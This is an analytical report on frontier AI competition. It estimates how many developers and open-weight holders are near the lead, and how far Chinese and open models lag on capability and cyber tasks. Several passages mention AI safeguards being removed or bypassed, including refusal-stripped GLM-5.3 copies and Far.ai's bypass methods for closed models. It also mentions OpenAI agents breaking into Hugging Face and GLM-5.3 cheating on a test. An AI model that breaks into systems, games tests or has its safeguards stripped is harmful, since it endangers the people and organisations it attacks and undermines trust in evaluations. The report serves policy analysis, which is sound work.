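Antitrust agencies worry about concentration because a few dominant firms can raise prices or shut out competitors. But concentration also has an advantage for someone who wants to correct the course of AI, because there are fewer companies to persuade. If Anthropic and SpaceXAI merged, the HHI among the five would rise by about 390 points to 2,610, and the agencies would have good reason to investigate. The merger would also leave one fewer company for a government to deal with if it were trying to get every leading developer to stop.

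The HHI is least helpful for determining how many capable developers there are outside the leading group, which is the question that matters most for the sufficiency claim. The index squares each developer's share, so small developers barely affect it. A developer with 1% of the world's compute adds only one point. At the end of 2025, that 1% was 160,000 H100e, enough for five simultaneous training runs of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

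## Counting Chinese developers and measuring their gap

Three of the eight developers within nine months of the lead are Chinese: Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek. A correction that relied only on American law would leave them free to continue. At least five other Chinese companies are arguably near the frontier.

| Developer | Latest flagship in 2026 | Weights | Backing | Months behind on September 1 |
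|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro (by October) | Open | Venture capital and Alibaba | 5.9 |
| Alibaba | Qwen4-Max Preview (November) | Closed | Its online shopping and cloud businesses | 5.9 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (September) | Open | The hedge fund High-Flyer | 6.8 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.3 (August) | Open | Listed in Hong Kong | 9.4 |
| MiniMax | MiniMax-M3 (June) | Earlier models open | Listed in Hong Kong | 12.8 |
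| Tencent | Hy4 (November) | Preview open; full version promised | Its games and WeChat businesses | Unknown |
| Xiaomi | MiMo-V2.6-Pro (September) | Open | Its phone and car businesses | Unknown |
| ByteDance | Doubao series | Closed | Its advertising business | Unknown |

The lags are based on ECI scores and are measured from the date when the leader last had the same score. Each lag is for the company's best-scoring model at the time (Kimi K3 for Moonshot, for example), which is not always the newer flagship in the second column.

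On September 1, two Chinese developers, Moonshot and Alibaba, were narrowly within six months of the frontier, though not on the trend-line method. Those two, along with DeepSeek and Z.ai, were within twelve months on both methods. MiniMax missed the twelve-month cutoff by less than a month. Tencent, Xiaomi and ByteDance have no lag estimates in these figures, so the true number within twelve months could be as high as seven, rather than four. ByteDance's is the most serious missing estimate. It had already trained a model with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP by mid-2025, and its Doubao app leads the Chinese market in making money from AI, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026).

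The "open" label can change from one release to the next. In August, Alibaba announced that it would publish the weights of Qwen 3.8 Max, a first for its top series. Three months later, it offered Qwen4-Max Preview only by monthly subscription, with no benchmark scores or stated plan to open the weights, according to OhmyNews' *AI에이전트, 딥시크·텐센트·알리바바의 세 가지 답안지*. Z.ai moved in the opposite direction with GLM-5.3. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (max)* listed the model as proprietary in August, but Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranks it first among open-weight models on Epoch AI's cyber index.

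### How far behind they are

Published estimates of the Chinese lag range from almost nothing to most of a year.

| Who measured | What they compared | Date | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best American and Chinese models on the ECI | Since 2023 | Seven months on average (range four to 14) |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, on nine benchmarks in five fields | April 2026 | About eight months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, on its own set of evaluations | July 2026 | About six months |
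| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on cyber tasks | Mid-2026 | Four to seven months |
| Stanford AI Index | Users' votes between pairs of answers | 2026 | 2.7% |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | Scores on the benchmark LiveBench | October 2026 | 3% |
| Artificial Analysis | Scores on its Intelligence Index | Late October 2026 | 3 points |
| Artificial Analysis | Scores on a revised version of the index | Late November 2026 | 18 points |

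The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), the US government's AI evaluator, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI ran the model on chips it rented, with the settings DeepSeek recommends, and gave every model in a test the same tools and a controlled token budget. It then estimated each model's overall capability with a simpler formula related to the ECI's, which uses the same slope for every task.

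On the resulting scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. If DeepSeek V4 has an even chance of solving some task, Opus 4.6 should solve it about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93% of the time. Among older American flagships, the closest match for DeepSeek V4 was GPT-5, which OpenAI released about eight months before DeepSeek V4 came out. DeepSeek V4 scored only slightly higher than GPT-5.4 mini (749), a small and cheap American model.

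On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 was about as good as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. By that measure, V4 was two months behind, compared with eight months on tests chosen by others.

### Why the same model looks level on one test and months behind on another

CAISI's results for individual benchmarks explain much of the disagreement. The last column weights the nine benchmarks in this evaluation by CAISI's rule, which counts the five fields equally and the benchmarks within each field equally.

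| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 97% | 92% | 100% | 7% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 96% | 7% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 96% | 94% | 99% | 7% |
| FrontierScience (science) | 74% | 72% | 79% | 10% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 90% | 91% | 96% | 10% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 74% | 79% | 81% | 10% |
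| PortBench (software) | 44% | 60% | 78% | 10% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | 32% | 46% | 71% | 20% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | 46% | 63% | 79% | 20% |

DeepSeek V4 beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics contests, where every strong model scores close to full marks. It fell 14 to 17 points behind on PortBench, CTF-Archive-Diamond and ARC-AGI-2. PortBench asks a model to rewrite a command-line program in another programming language, and CTF-Archive-Diamond consists of 285 difficult hacking puzzles. Both require many steps, and an early mistake can spoil the rest. The two models would therefore look level in a comparison made up mostly of exam questions, despite the wide gap on longer tasks.

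Some Chinese developers also have a financial reason to do well on public tests, because their scores on the Artificial Analysis index directly affect their share prices and ability to raise money, according to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*. Many laboratories, including American ones, buy training data for the benchmarks on which they are behind. The resulting improvement can be real, but it may not carry over to tasks that nobody trained for. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding, but CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a software benchmark that CAISI wrote itself and that no developer could have trained on.

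Tools can also hide a gap in what a model knows. OhmyNews reports that on Humanity's Last Exam without tools, Claude Opus 5 scored 56.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 36.8. With web search and code execution, Opus 5 scored 63.6 and the DeepSeek model 63.9. Someone choosing an assistant for office work could reasonably call them equal. The scores without tools are probably more relevant to concerns about original scientific reasoning, although a dangerous user would also have tools.

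The smallest gaps come from measures that don't convert into time. Stanford's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, takes its 2.7% gap from a leaderboard where users see two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Such leaderboards turn votes into chess-style ratings. If the best model is rated about 1,500, then 2.7% is about 40 points, and users would prefer its answer to the Chinese model's about 56% of the time. Both models can handle most everyday requests, so votes on their answers are weak evidence of how they compare on hard problems.

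LiveBench, a benchmark of questions and puzzles, has a similar weakness near the top of its scale. DeepSeek's best score was 81.1 and Anthropic's was 83.4, and Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence called the DeepSeek model's performance comparable. But the model ranked only sixth, and just three of the top 15 models were Chinese.

#### The case against CAISI's tests

CAISI has an interest in finding that China is well behind. It belongs to the US Commerce Department, which restricts China's access to chips, and such a finding would help the government's controls look effective. Two of the nine benchmarks are also closed to the public, so DeepSeek cannot check them. A government laboratory could also, in principle, test a foreign model poorly.

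CAISI answers part of this. It committed to its set of benchmarks in advance, so it did not pick the ones on which DeepSeek did worst. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own result on GPQA-Diamond, which makes a faulty setup unlikely. Keeping tests private stops developers from training on them. One of the two private tests, the ARC-AGI-2 set, comes from the ARC Prize Foundation rather than CAISI, and it shows the same pattern as PortBench.

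However, committing to a set of tests in advance does not make them neutral. The three benchmarks on which DeepSeek V4 did worst have half the total weight, while the three on which it beat Opus 4.6 most consistently together have a fifth. Weighting all nine benchmarks equally would probably give a shorter lag. CAISI's weighting seems defensible for judging danger, since long tasks and hacking are closer to what people fear than contest mathematics, but its data could also support figures other than eight months. CAISI has also reported a smaller gap, finding GLM-5.2, released in June, about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months old.

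#### Cyber skills

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found a shorter lag on narrow cyber skills, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 465*. Across the institute's 70 tests, GLM-5.2 was closest to Claude Opus 4.6, which was released 4.3 months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro fell between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap was somewhat longer on simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a whole attack.

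The gap between Chinese and American models can be large on the hardest tasks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and the best American models completed it in six or seven. In another test, on 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so in 20 cases on average.

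The institutes switched off the American models' safeguards for these tests. The versions on public sale refuse many cyber tasks, which may partly explain why a DeepSeek model came second overall in a cybersecurity ranking reported by 박 (2026) in *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권*. That same autumn, Barry put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind on cyber skills.

### Chips, money and people

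Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies own just over 5% of the world's AI compute. Of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, that is about a million, roughly what Meta's lab alone had available. The estimate leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, so they can use more compute than this, perhaps much more.

Renting computing capacity abroad seems to have mattered for Chinese developers. The US Commerce Department recently tightened its rules on how data centers lend capacity to Chinese customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The article cites reports that Asian data centers now have spare capacity and that Z.ai has delayed releases because it lacks advanced chips. If both reports are right, ownership figures left out a substantial part of the compute behind Chinese models.

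Domestic chips are so far a partial substitute for Nvidia's. DeepSeek is moving its software to Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT performs about one quadrillion 8-bit operations a second, roughly half as many as an H100. At 4-bit precision, Nvidia's new Rubin chip is about 18 to 25 times as fast as the Ascend. The gap in memory is smaller. Rubin has twice the capacity and about five times the speed, so Ascend chips may be less disadvantaged in running models than in training them.

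China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that this won't make up for China's weaker chips, since cheap power helps a company run inefficient chips but doesn't supply the advanced ones it lacks. Qian also doubts that China has an advantage in people or data. DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025, and leading Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth of American salaries. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 still worked at one in 2025.

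Chinese developers also earn far less, with about a tenth of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue. CAISI puts Z.ai's 2025 revenue at $105 million, which is less than 1% of what OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud compute that year. Lower prices are one reason for the gap. According to OhmyNews, a million output tokens cost $14 with GPT-5.2, about $2.50 with Tencent's Hy4 and $0.60 with DeepSeek. Lea thinks the Chinese industry could remain unprofitable until 2030 because more than 1,100 language models compete in its home market.

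Low revenue has not yet stopped Chinese developers. Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Xiaomi can fund AI from their other businesses. DeepSeek has reportedly hired underwriters for a Shanghai listing, and a funding round before the listing would value the company at about $74 billion (Peng, 2026, *DeepSeek Ships V4.1-Flash, Enflame Goes Public, and Anthropic's New Accusation*). Efficient designs also let developers do more with the chips they have. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has 552 billion parameters but uses as few as 8 to 16 billion of them for each token.

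Lea sees the progress made under these limits as a sign that export controls don't work well. The evidence doesn't settle this, because nobody knows how good Chinese models would be with unrestricted access to Nvidia's chips. A steady lag of half a year is consistent with the controls having no effect, but also with the controls being the only thing keeping China from catching up.

### How much they learn from American models

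Some of the catching up may come from distillation. According to scaling01, Anthropic has reported several times that it traced large-scale copying of its models' outputs to Chinese laboratories. Several of the leading Chinese developers deny that they rely on distillation. Anthropic is a competitor, but it can see its own customers' traffic, so its claim that copying happens is more credible than any claim about how much the copying helped.

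To estimate when large-scale copying began, scaling01 looked for a point at which Chinese progress became unusually fast. On the Artificial Analysis index, Chinese developers have improved faster than American ones since some time between August and October 2025, despite having less compute. The difference remains after correcting for gains being harder near the top of a bounded scale. But scaling01 does not consider this a good estimate, and lists other possible explanations. Chinese developers may have improved faster because the leaders had already shown which directions work, or because the index tests visible skills that developers can train for directly. The comparison also used the two fastest-improving Chinese companies, whose risky bets may have paid off.

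The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason for Kimi K3's weakness at hacking, presumably because the public versions of American models refuse to write exploits. A model trained on their outputs would have few examples to learn from, so it would be strong in general but weak at cyberattacks, which is what the institutes found. Moonshot may also have put little effort into cyber skills or lacked the compute to train for them, and the test results can't distinguish between these explanations.

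American companies are making it harder to copy their models through distillation. Anthropic described stronger defences in October, and developers increasingly hide the step-by-step reasoning their models produce before answering. Tom's Hardware cites a report that this has become a problem for DeepSeek. If Chinese progress slows over the next year, distillation will look more important, although the curbs on rented chips took effect at about the same time and would also slow progress.

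If Chinese developers depend heavily on American outputs, they would need longer than the measured lag to catch up after a halt by the American leaders. But DeepSeek-V3 and its successors achieved strong results with very little compute, which suggests real engineering skill, so it would be unwise to count on the extra time.

### Whether the gap is closing

The gap narrowed between late 2025 and the summer of 2026. At the end of 2025, the best Chinese score on the ECI was Qwen3-Max's 145.3, which the American model o3 had passed in April, about eight and a half months earlier. By September 1, 2026, the lag was 5.9 months. On cyber tasks, UK AISI measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025 and four to seven months in mid-2026. Lea's figure for LiveBench fell from 15% in early 2026 to 9% in May and 3% in October.

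Over a longer period, the change looks more like a fluctuation. A lag of eight and a half months was somewhat longer than Epoch AI's seven-month average, and a lag of six months was somewhat shorter. The lag also falls whenever a Chinese company releases a strong model, then grows until the next one. Kimi K3 was about four and a half months behind when Moonshot announced it, and by September the same model was about six months behind.

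In July, scaling01 extended the trends and projected that Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index but never on the ECI. On the ECI, Z.ai had been gaining 16 points a year and Moonshot 14, about the same as OpenAI but less than Anthropic's 18 to 25. If the ECI trend held, a Chinese model would match Claude Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it. Scaling01 suspects that the gap looked small that summer because American companies were holding back their strongest models.

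The most recent results point to a wider gap but are hard to interpret. In late October, Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked fourth on the Artificial Analysis index, three points behind the best American model. A month later, it scored 47 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. In between, American companies had released stronger models, and Artificial Analysis had revised its methods in ways that lowered the Chinese models' relative scores, for example by testing how often a model makes things up.

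Tom's Hardware projects that the gap could grow to nine months, by adding the expected effect of the new restrictions to Mozilla's September estimate of three to six months. It also cites Epoch AI's six-to-seven-month figure as a gap in general intelligence, when that figure covers only cyber skills. The evidence so far best supports a lag that fluctuates around six to eight months, with no lasting trend towards zero. The gap could plausibly widen in late 2026, but confirming that would require a new set of scores on an unchanged index.

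### One actor or several

Chinese developers clearly behave as separate commercial competitors, although people who speak of a race with "China" treat them as one. They undercut each other's prices, raise money separately and make opposite decisions about whether to release their weights. Qian notes that they have little incentive even to exchange data with one another. The leading Chinese developer has also changed several times. In its evaluations, CAISI rated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the best Chinese model in November 2025 and DeepSeek V4 Pro the best in April 2026. By June, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model from any country, and in July Moonshot overtook it with Kimi K3. CAISI had already noted in 2025 that the number of Chinese companies at the domestic frontier was growing.

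These companies do have some ties. Alibaba has invested in Moonshot while competing with it, and Tencent sells access to DeepSeek's and Z.ai's models alongside its own. But a decision by Alibaba to hold back a dangerous model would not bind Moonshot, let alone DeepSeek or ByteDance. At least four Chinese companies would therefore have to sign a voluntary agreement among the world's leading developers for it to cover everyone within twelve months of the lead.

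An order from Beijing would be different because all eight companies in the table are subject to the same government. In a treaty between states, China counts as one party if its government wants to enforce the terms and can tell what its companies are training, including on chips they rent abroad.

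## Counting those who hold open-weight models

An order from Beijing could stop Chinese companies from training or releasing another model, but it could not recall the models they have already released. When Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 in late August 2026, the number of frontier developers stayed the same, but an unknown number of organizations became able to use the model without Z.ai's permission. Nobody keeps a list of the holders, and any of them can pass on a copy.

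In early September, Z.ai's page for GLM-5.3 on Hugging Face showed 410,074 downloads in the previous month. Download counts are a poor guide to the number of holders, because automated systems may download the same model repeatedly, while a company may download it once and copy it to all its offices. Some people who download a model also cannot run it.

### Four abilities

Holding a copy of a frontier model takes far fewer resources than running it for many users, modifying it, or training its successor. The table gives rough requirements for each, based on GLM-5.3 where possible.

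| Ability | Hardware | Money | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding a copy | One hard drive | Very little | Downloading a file |
| Running it at scale | Eight high-end chips for one copy; thousands for a public service | Tens of dollars an hour to rent one server; many millions for a public service | System administration for one copy; an experienced team for a service |
| Modifying it | Between one server and about a dozen | Hundreds to tens of thousands of dollars | Machine-learning engineering |
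| Training its successor | Thousands of chips, or hundreds of thousands to compete for the lead | Tens of millions of dollars, or billions to compete for the lead | A large research team |

GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, which take up 753 gigabytes at one byte each. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so six of them can hold the weights, and a standard server of eight leaves room for the text the model is working on. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes running GLM-5.2, which has the same base model as GLM-5.3, in this one-byte format on rented H200s and newer chips.

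The easiest modification is quantization, which stores each parameter in fewer bits so that the model fits on fewer chips, but usually lowers quality somewhat. Fine-tuning the whole model is harder. The usual method needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter during training, or 12 terabytes for GLM-5.3, which would take 86 H200s. Less demanding methods train only a small set of added weights. By early September, other people had published 37 quantized versions of GLM-5.3 on Hugging Face but only three fine-tuned ones.

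Training a successor is the only one of the four abilities that makes an organization a new frontier developer. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek V4 Pro took 9.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train, about what 2,800 H100s could do in 100 days at 40% utilization. Many companies could get that much compute, but the estimate excludes the experiments before the final run, and DeepSeek V4 Pro was months behind the best models. Competing for the lead costs far more. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI.

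GLM-5.3 shows that modifying a model can be enough to produce its successor. Z.ai says that all of its gains over GLM-5.2 came from post-training, without a new base model. In two months, the score on ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, rose from 24.4 to 54.4 by Z.ai's own measurements. Since GLM-5.2's weights were public, another company could have attempted the same, though it would have needed Z.ai's training data, methods and compute, or good substitutes. A company that succeeded should be counted as a frontier developer, even though it started from downloaded weights.

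### Who downloads, adapts and hosts open models

The best evidence on downloads is *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), which uses Hugging Face's full download history from June 2020 to August 2025. It counts at most one download of a model per user per day and excludes models with fewer than 200 downloads, leaving 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models.

Many users get a model from someone other than the company that trained it. Among models published between August 2024 and August 2025, the most popular source was lmstudio-community, an online group that repackages other developers' models, with 16.4% of downloads. DeepSeek's own account had 9.6%. Longpre and colleagues describe a new layer of intermediaries who quantize, fine-tune and repackage models. If DeepSeek deleted a model from its page, the intermediaries' copies would remain.

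Most of the 2.2 billion downloads were not of frontier models. The average model downloaded before late 2022 had 217 million parameters. By 2025 the average was 17 times its 2020 level, which suggests a few billion parameters, a tiny fraction of GLM-5.3's 753 billion. The data also end a year before GLM-5.3 came out. They are useful for studying how copies spread, but not for counting the organizations that hold a frontier model.

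Large-scale use is easier to trace because it needs so many chips. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fireworks, which runs open-weight models for customers, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day. That is twice the volume that went through OpenAI's interface for developers at the end of March. The comparison somewhat overstates Fireworks's relative size, since it sets an August figure against a March one and leaves out ChatGPT. But it shows that a host can serve leading models on a huge scale without having trained any of them. A government could order such a host to stop offering a dangerous model, though this would not affect anyone running a private copy.

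### How far behind open models are

The lag between closed and open-weight models determines how long a new capability is available only from developers who can still withdraw it. Epoch AI found that from January 2023 to October 2025, open-weight models lagged by an average of three months, with a gap of about 7 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For January 1 to May 28, 2026, it found a lag of four months and a gap of 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11 points.

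At the frontier's pace of 14 points a year, a gap of 8 points equals almost seven months, not four. About two months of the difference come from Epoch AI's lenient rule for catching up. For each day in the period, Epoch AI found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. An open model counted as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the bootstrap samples, so it could count as level even when it was probably worse. If it had needed a higher score than the frontier model, the average lag would have been six months. Uneven progress at the frontier probably explains the rest of the difference.

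A sensible estimate is that an open model might catch up with closed models in four months at the earliest, and probably will in six or seven. Both figures could be too short, because developers of closed models hold back some of their best systems and open models tend to do worse on private tests.

Open models lag much further behind closed ones on private benchmarks than on public ones. *How far behind are open models* (2026), a study published on the forum LessWrong, uses 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight at least partly private. It divides most of them into steps of five percentage points and, for each step, measures the time between the first closed model to reach that score and the first open one. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview reached several scores in September 2024 that DeepSeek-R1 matched in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. Across about 110 comparisons, the current lag was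 roughly four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones.

Training towards public tests is the most likely explanation, but the lag measured on private tests could be too long. Testers often run Chinese models through outside hosts to keep private questions secret, and a faulty setup there can lower the scores. Closed models may also have an unfair advantage on some of these benchmarks. For example, OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath. Developers reported many of the scores in the older data themselves.

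The newest estimate of the lag is the shortest since Epoch AI's first study. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on December 3 and Amazon's open-weight Ergo 177 days behind. According to a Japanese HeadTopics summary, Raschka used one fixed version of an Artificial Analysis index, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out. Artificial Analysis has tended to show shorter lags than the ECI, so three months is probably near the low end of the plausible range.

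### Cyber skills and GLM-5.2

A short lag matters most for dangerous skills, of which evaluators have studied cyberattacks most closely. In July 2026, Britain's AISI published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which gave each model five attempts at each of 70 tasks. A data analyst with little security training could do the easiest tasks, while the hardest needed ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 lagged the frontier by about four months at every level of difficulty. On simulated networks, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

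UK AISI treats the longer figure as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than tasks. A model can also get stuck on a network either because it can't hack the next machine or because it can't follow a long plan.

CAISI put GLM-5.2 about six months behind overall but found its cyber skills close to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months before it. The best closed models of the time were still well ahead on ExploitBench, where GLM-5.2 earned 21% of the available marks, compared with 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Claude Mythos Preview.

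UK AISI cautioned that its estimate of open models' lag did not show whether they would soon repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. A month later, GLM-5.3 seemed to do so, at least on one test. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3's weights came out less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

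Wider tests suggest a longer lag. Barry found GLM-5.3 to be six to seven months behind on a cyber index that draws on the method in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, which combines about fifteen benchmarks, mostly on writing exploits. The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 realistic attack scenarios, and the model completed three of them at least once. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), this was Irregular's best result for an open model, but closed models had begun the same progression eight months earlier with GPT-5.2. In a separate test, GLM-5.3 had to find planted flaws, and in about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, it drew on code it had memorized. Closed models do this too, so scores on well-known software probably overstate how well any of these models would find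 flaws in unfamiliar code.

| Source | What it compared | Period | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | ECI | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | ECI | January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 with a stricter rule) |
| *How far behind are open models* | Nine public benchmarks | 2026 | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Eight private benchmarks | 2026 | 8 to 10 months |
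| Raschka | A fixed Artificial Analysis index | December 2026 | 3 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, overall capability | July 2026 | 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, cyber skills | July 2026 | 4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber skills | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months (6 to 10 for most of 2025) |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, cyber skills | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

Closed models sold to the public refuse many dangerous requests, so capability is only part of the comparison. GLM-5.2 also refused most of CAISI's openly malicious questions, but it never refused any of ten exploit-development tasks. In tests by the non-profit SaferAI, GLM-5.2 refused none of the cyberattack and biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber test, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

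People who run a model on their own hardware can remove its safeguards, so stronger refusals would not have solved the problem. Kumari reports that Anthropic weakened GLM-5.3's refusals and that the model kept most of its abilities. Versions without safeguards were online within days of Anthropic's tests, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno.

### How many actors reach the leader's level

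The lag and the download figures allow a rough estimate of how many actors will control a model as good as today's best. An actor here is an organization that can use such a model without anyone else being able to withdraw it. On September 1, 2026, there were two such developers by ECI score, Anthropic and OpenAI. The estimate moves forward by one lag, taken as seven months, and assumes that:

- other developers need as long to reach the leaders' September level as they were behind in September;
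- at least one of them releases the weights of a model at that level;
- people download it about as often in its first weeks as they did GLM-5.3, or 410,000 times;
- one download in a hundred represents a separate organization that keeps a full copy;
- one in ten of those organizations owns or rents a server that can run it.

The result is 4,100 holders, of whom 410 can run the model. The last two assumptions are guesses, and the result is very sensitive to them. If only one download in a thousand represents a separate organization, there are about 40 actors. If one in ten does, and half of those organizations have a suitable server, there are about 20,000. Even the low figure is twenty times the number in September. The length of the lag affects the timing much more than the number of actors.

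Counting every holder equally makes sense for harm that takes only one server, such as an attack on a hospital's network. For dangers that need a lot of compute, such as running thousands of copies of a model to speed up AI research, a better measure is the effective number of actors, weighted by compute. By the compute they had at the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic count as 1.9 equal actors. Once a model's weights are public, anyone with enough AI chips can run it, so the effective number could approach that for all the world's compute, which is between 10 and 31.

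| What the actor can do | September 2026 | One lag later |
|---|---|---|
| Run a model at the September level, each actor counted equally | 2 | About 400 (plausibly 40 to 20,000) |
| Run such a model, weighted by compute | 1.9 | 10 to 31 |
| Train such a model | 2 | 8 |

The last row comes from the capability count, in which six more developers were less than seven months behind. It grows much more slowly than the first row because downloading a model doesn't give anyone the means to train the next one. By then the leaders would probably be another 8 ECI points ahead, so the holders would have September's level of capability but would still be behind the frontier.

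The hardware limit also weakens with time. An August 2025 study listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year of their release. If that still holds, many people with a good gaming computer could run a model as capable as the September 2026 frontier by late 2027.

### The dispute over open release

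Supporters of open release argue that it helps defenders as well as attackers. A hospital or bank can run an open model on its own machines without sending private data to another company, and the developer can't later change or withdraw that copy. Outside researchers can examine the weights directly, which some kinds of safety research require. UK AISI warns about the risks of open weights but also uses them for some of its work.

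Hugging Face, for example, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Cost strengthens his argument because many defenders have small budgets, though attackers can get the same prices. UK AISI estimates that one long run on a simulated network cost $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

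SaferAI's Henry Papadatos thinks Delangue overstates the case. He says a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, but a hospital can't. A test that Epoch AI published in October supports his point about speed. GLM-5.3 used Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users to build working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each. Users were exposed until the update arrived, even though the flaws had already been found and fixed.

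The companies that warn about open models also compete with them. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, issued a warning after GLM-5.3 was announced, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, and Anthropic published its critical tests some weeks later. Cloutier and colleagues note that cheap open models could be disastrous for both companies' profit margins. That is a reason to check the companies' claims, but UK AISI and CAISI, which sell no models, reached similar conclusions about capabilities and safeguards. Closed models have serious weaknesses too. The non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of methods that bypassed the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on almost any request. Developers of closed models can at least fix such weaknesses and ban abusive users.

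The dispute is largely about whether defenders can act before attackers get an equally good open model. UK AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and repair weaknesses. A lag of four to seven months may be enough for a large software company that updates its products automatically, but probably not for hospitals and small firms with old equipment. Even if openness does more good than harm overall, it makes mistakes much harder to correct, because nobody can undo a release.

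### Delayed and withheld releases

Some developers of open models have become more cautious. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 but held back its weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, working with vetted security partners during that time. Two weeks adds little to a lag of six months, and people were still able to remove the strengthened safeguards. The delay was mainly useful as a precedent, since it showed that a company committed to open release would still wait for safety reasons.

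Meta released the weights of its Llama 4 models in April 2025, but a year later it offered its new flagship, Muse Spark, only as a closed model. It still releases some open models, including Muse Glimmer in August 2026, as Hindustan Times reported. OpenAI similarly released the open-weight gpt-oss-120b two days before GPT-5 in August 2025, and the open model scored 9 ECI points lower. A developer can therefore release weights regularly without releasing those of its most capable model.

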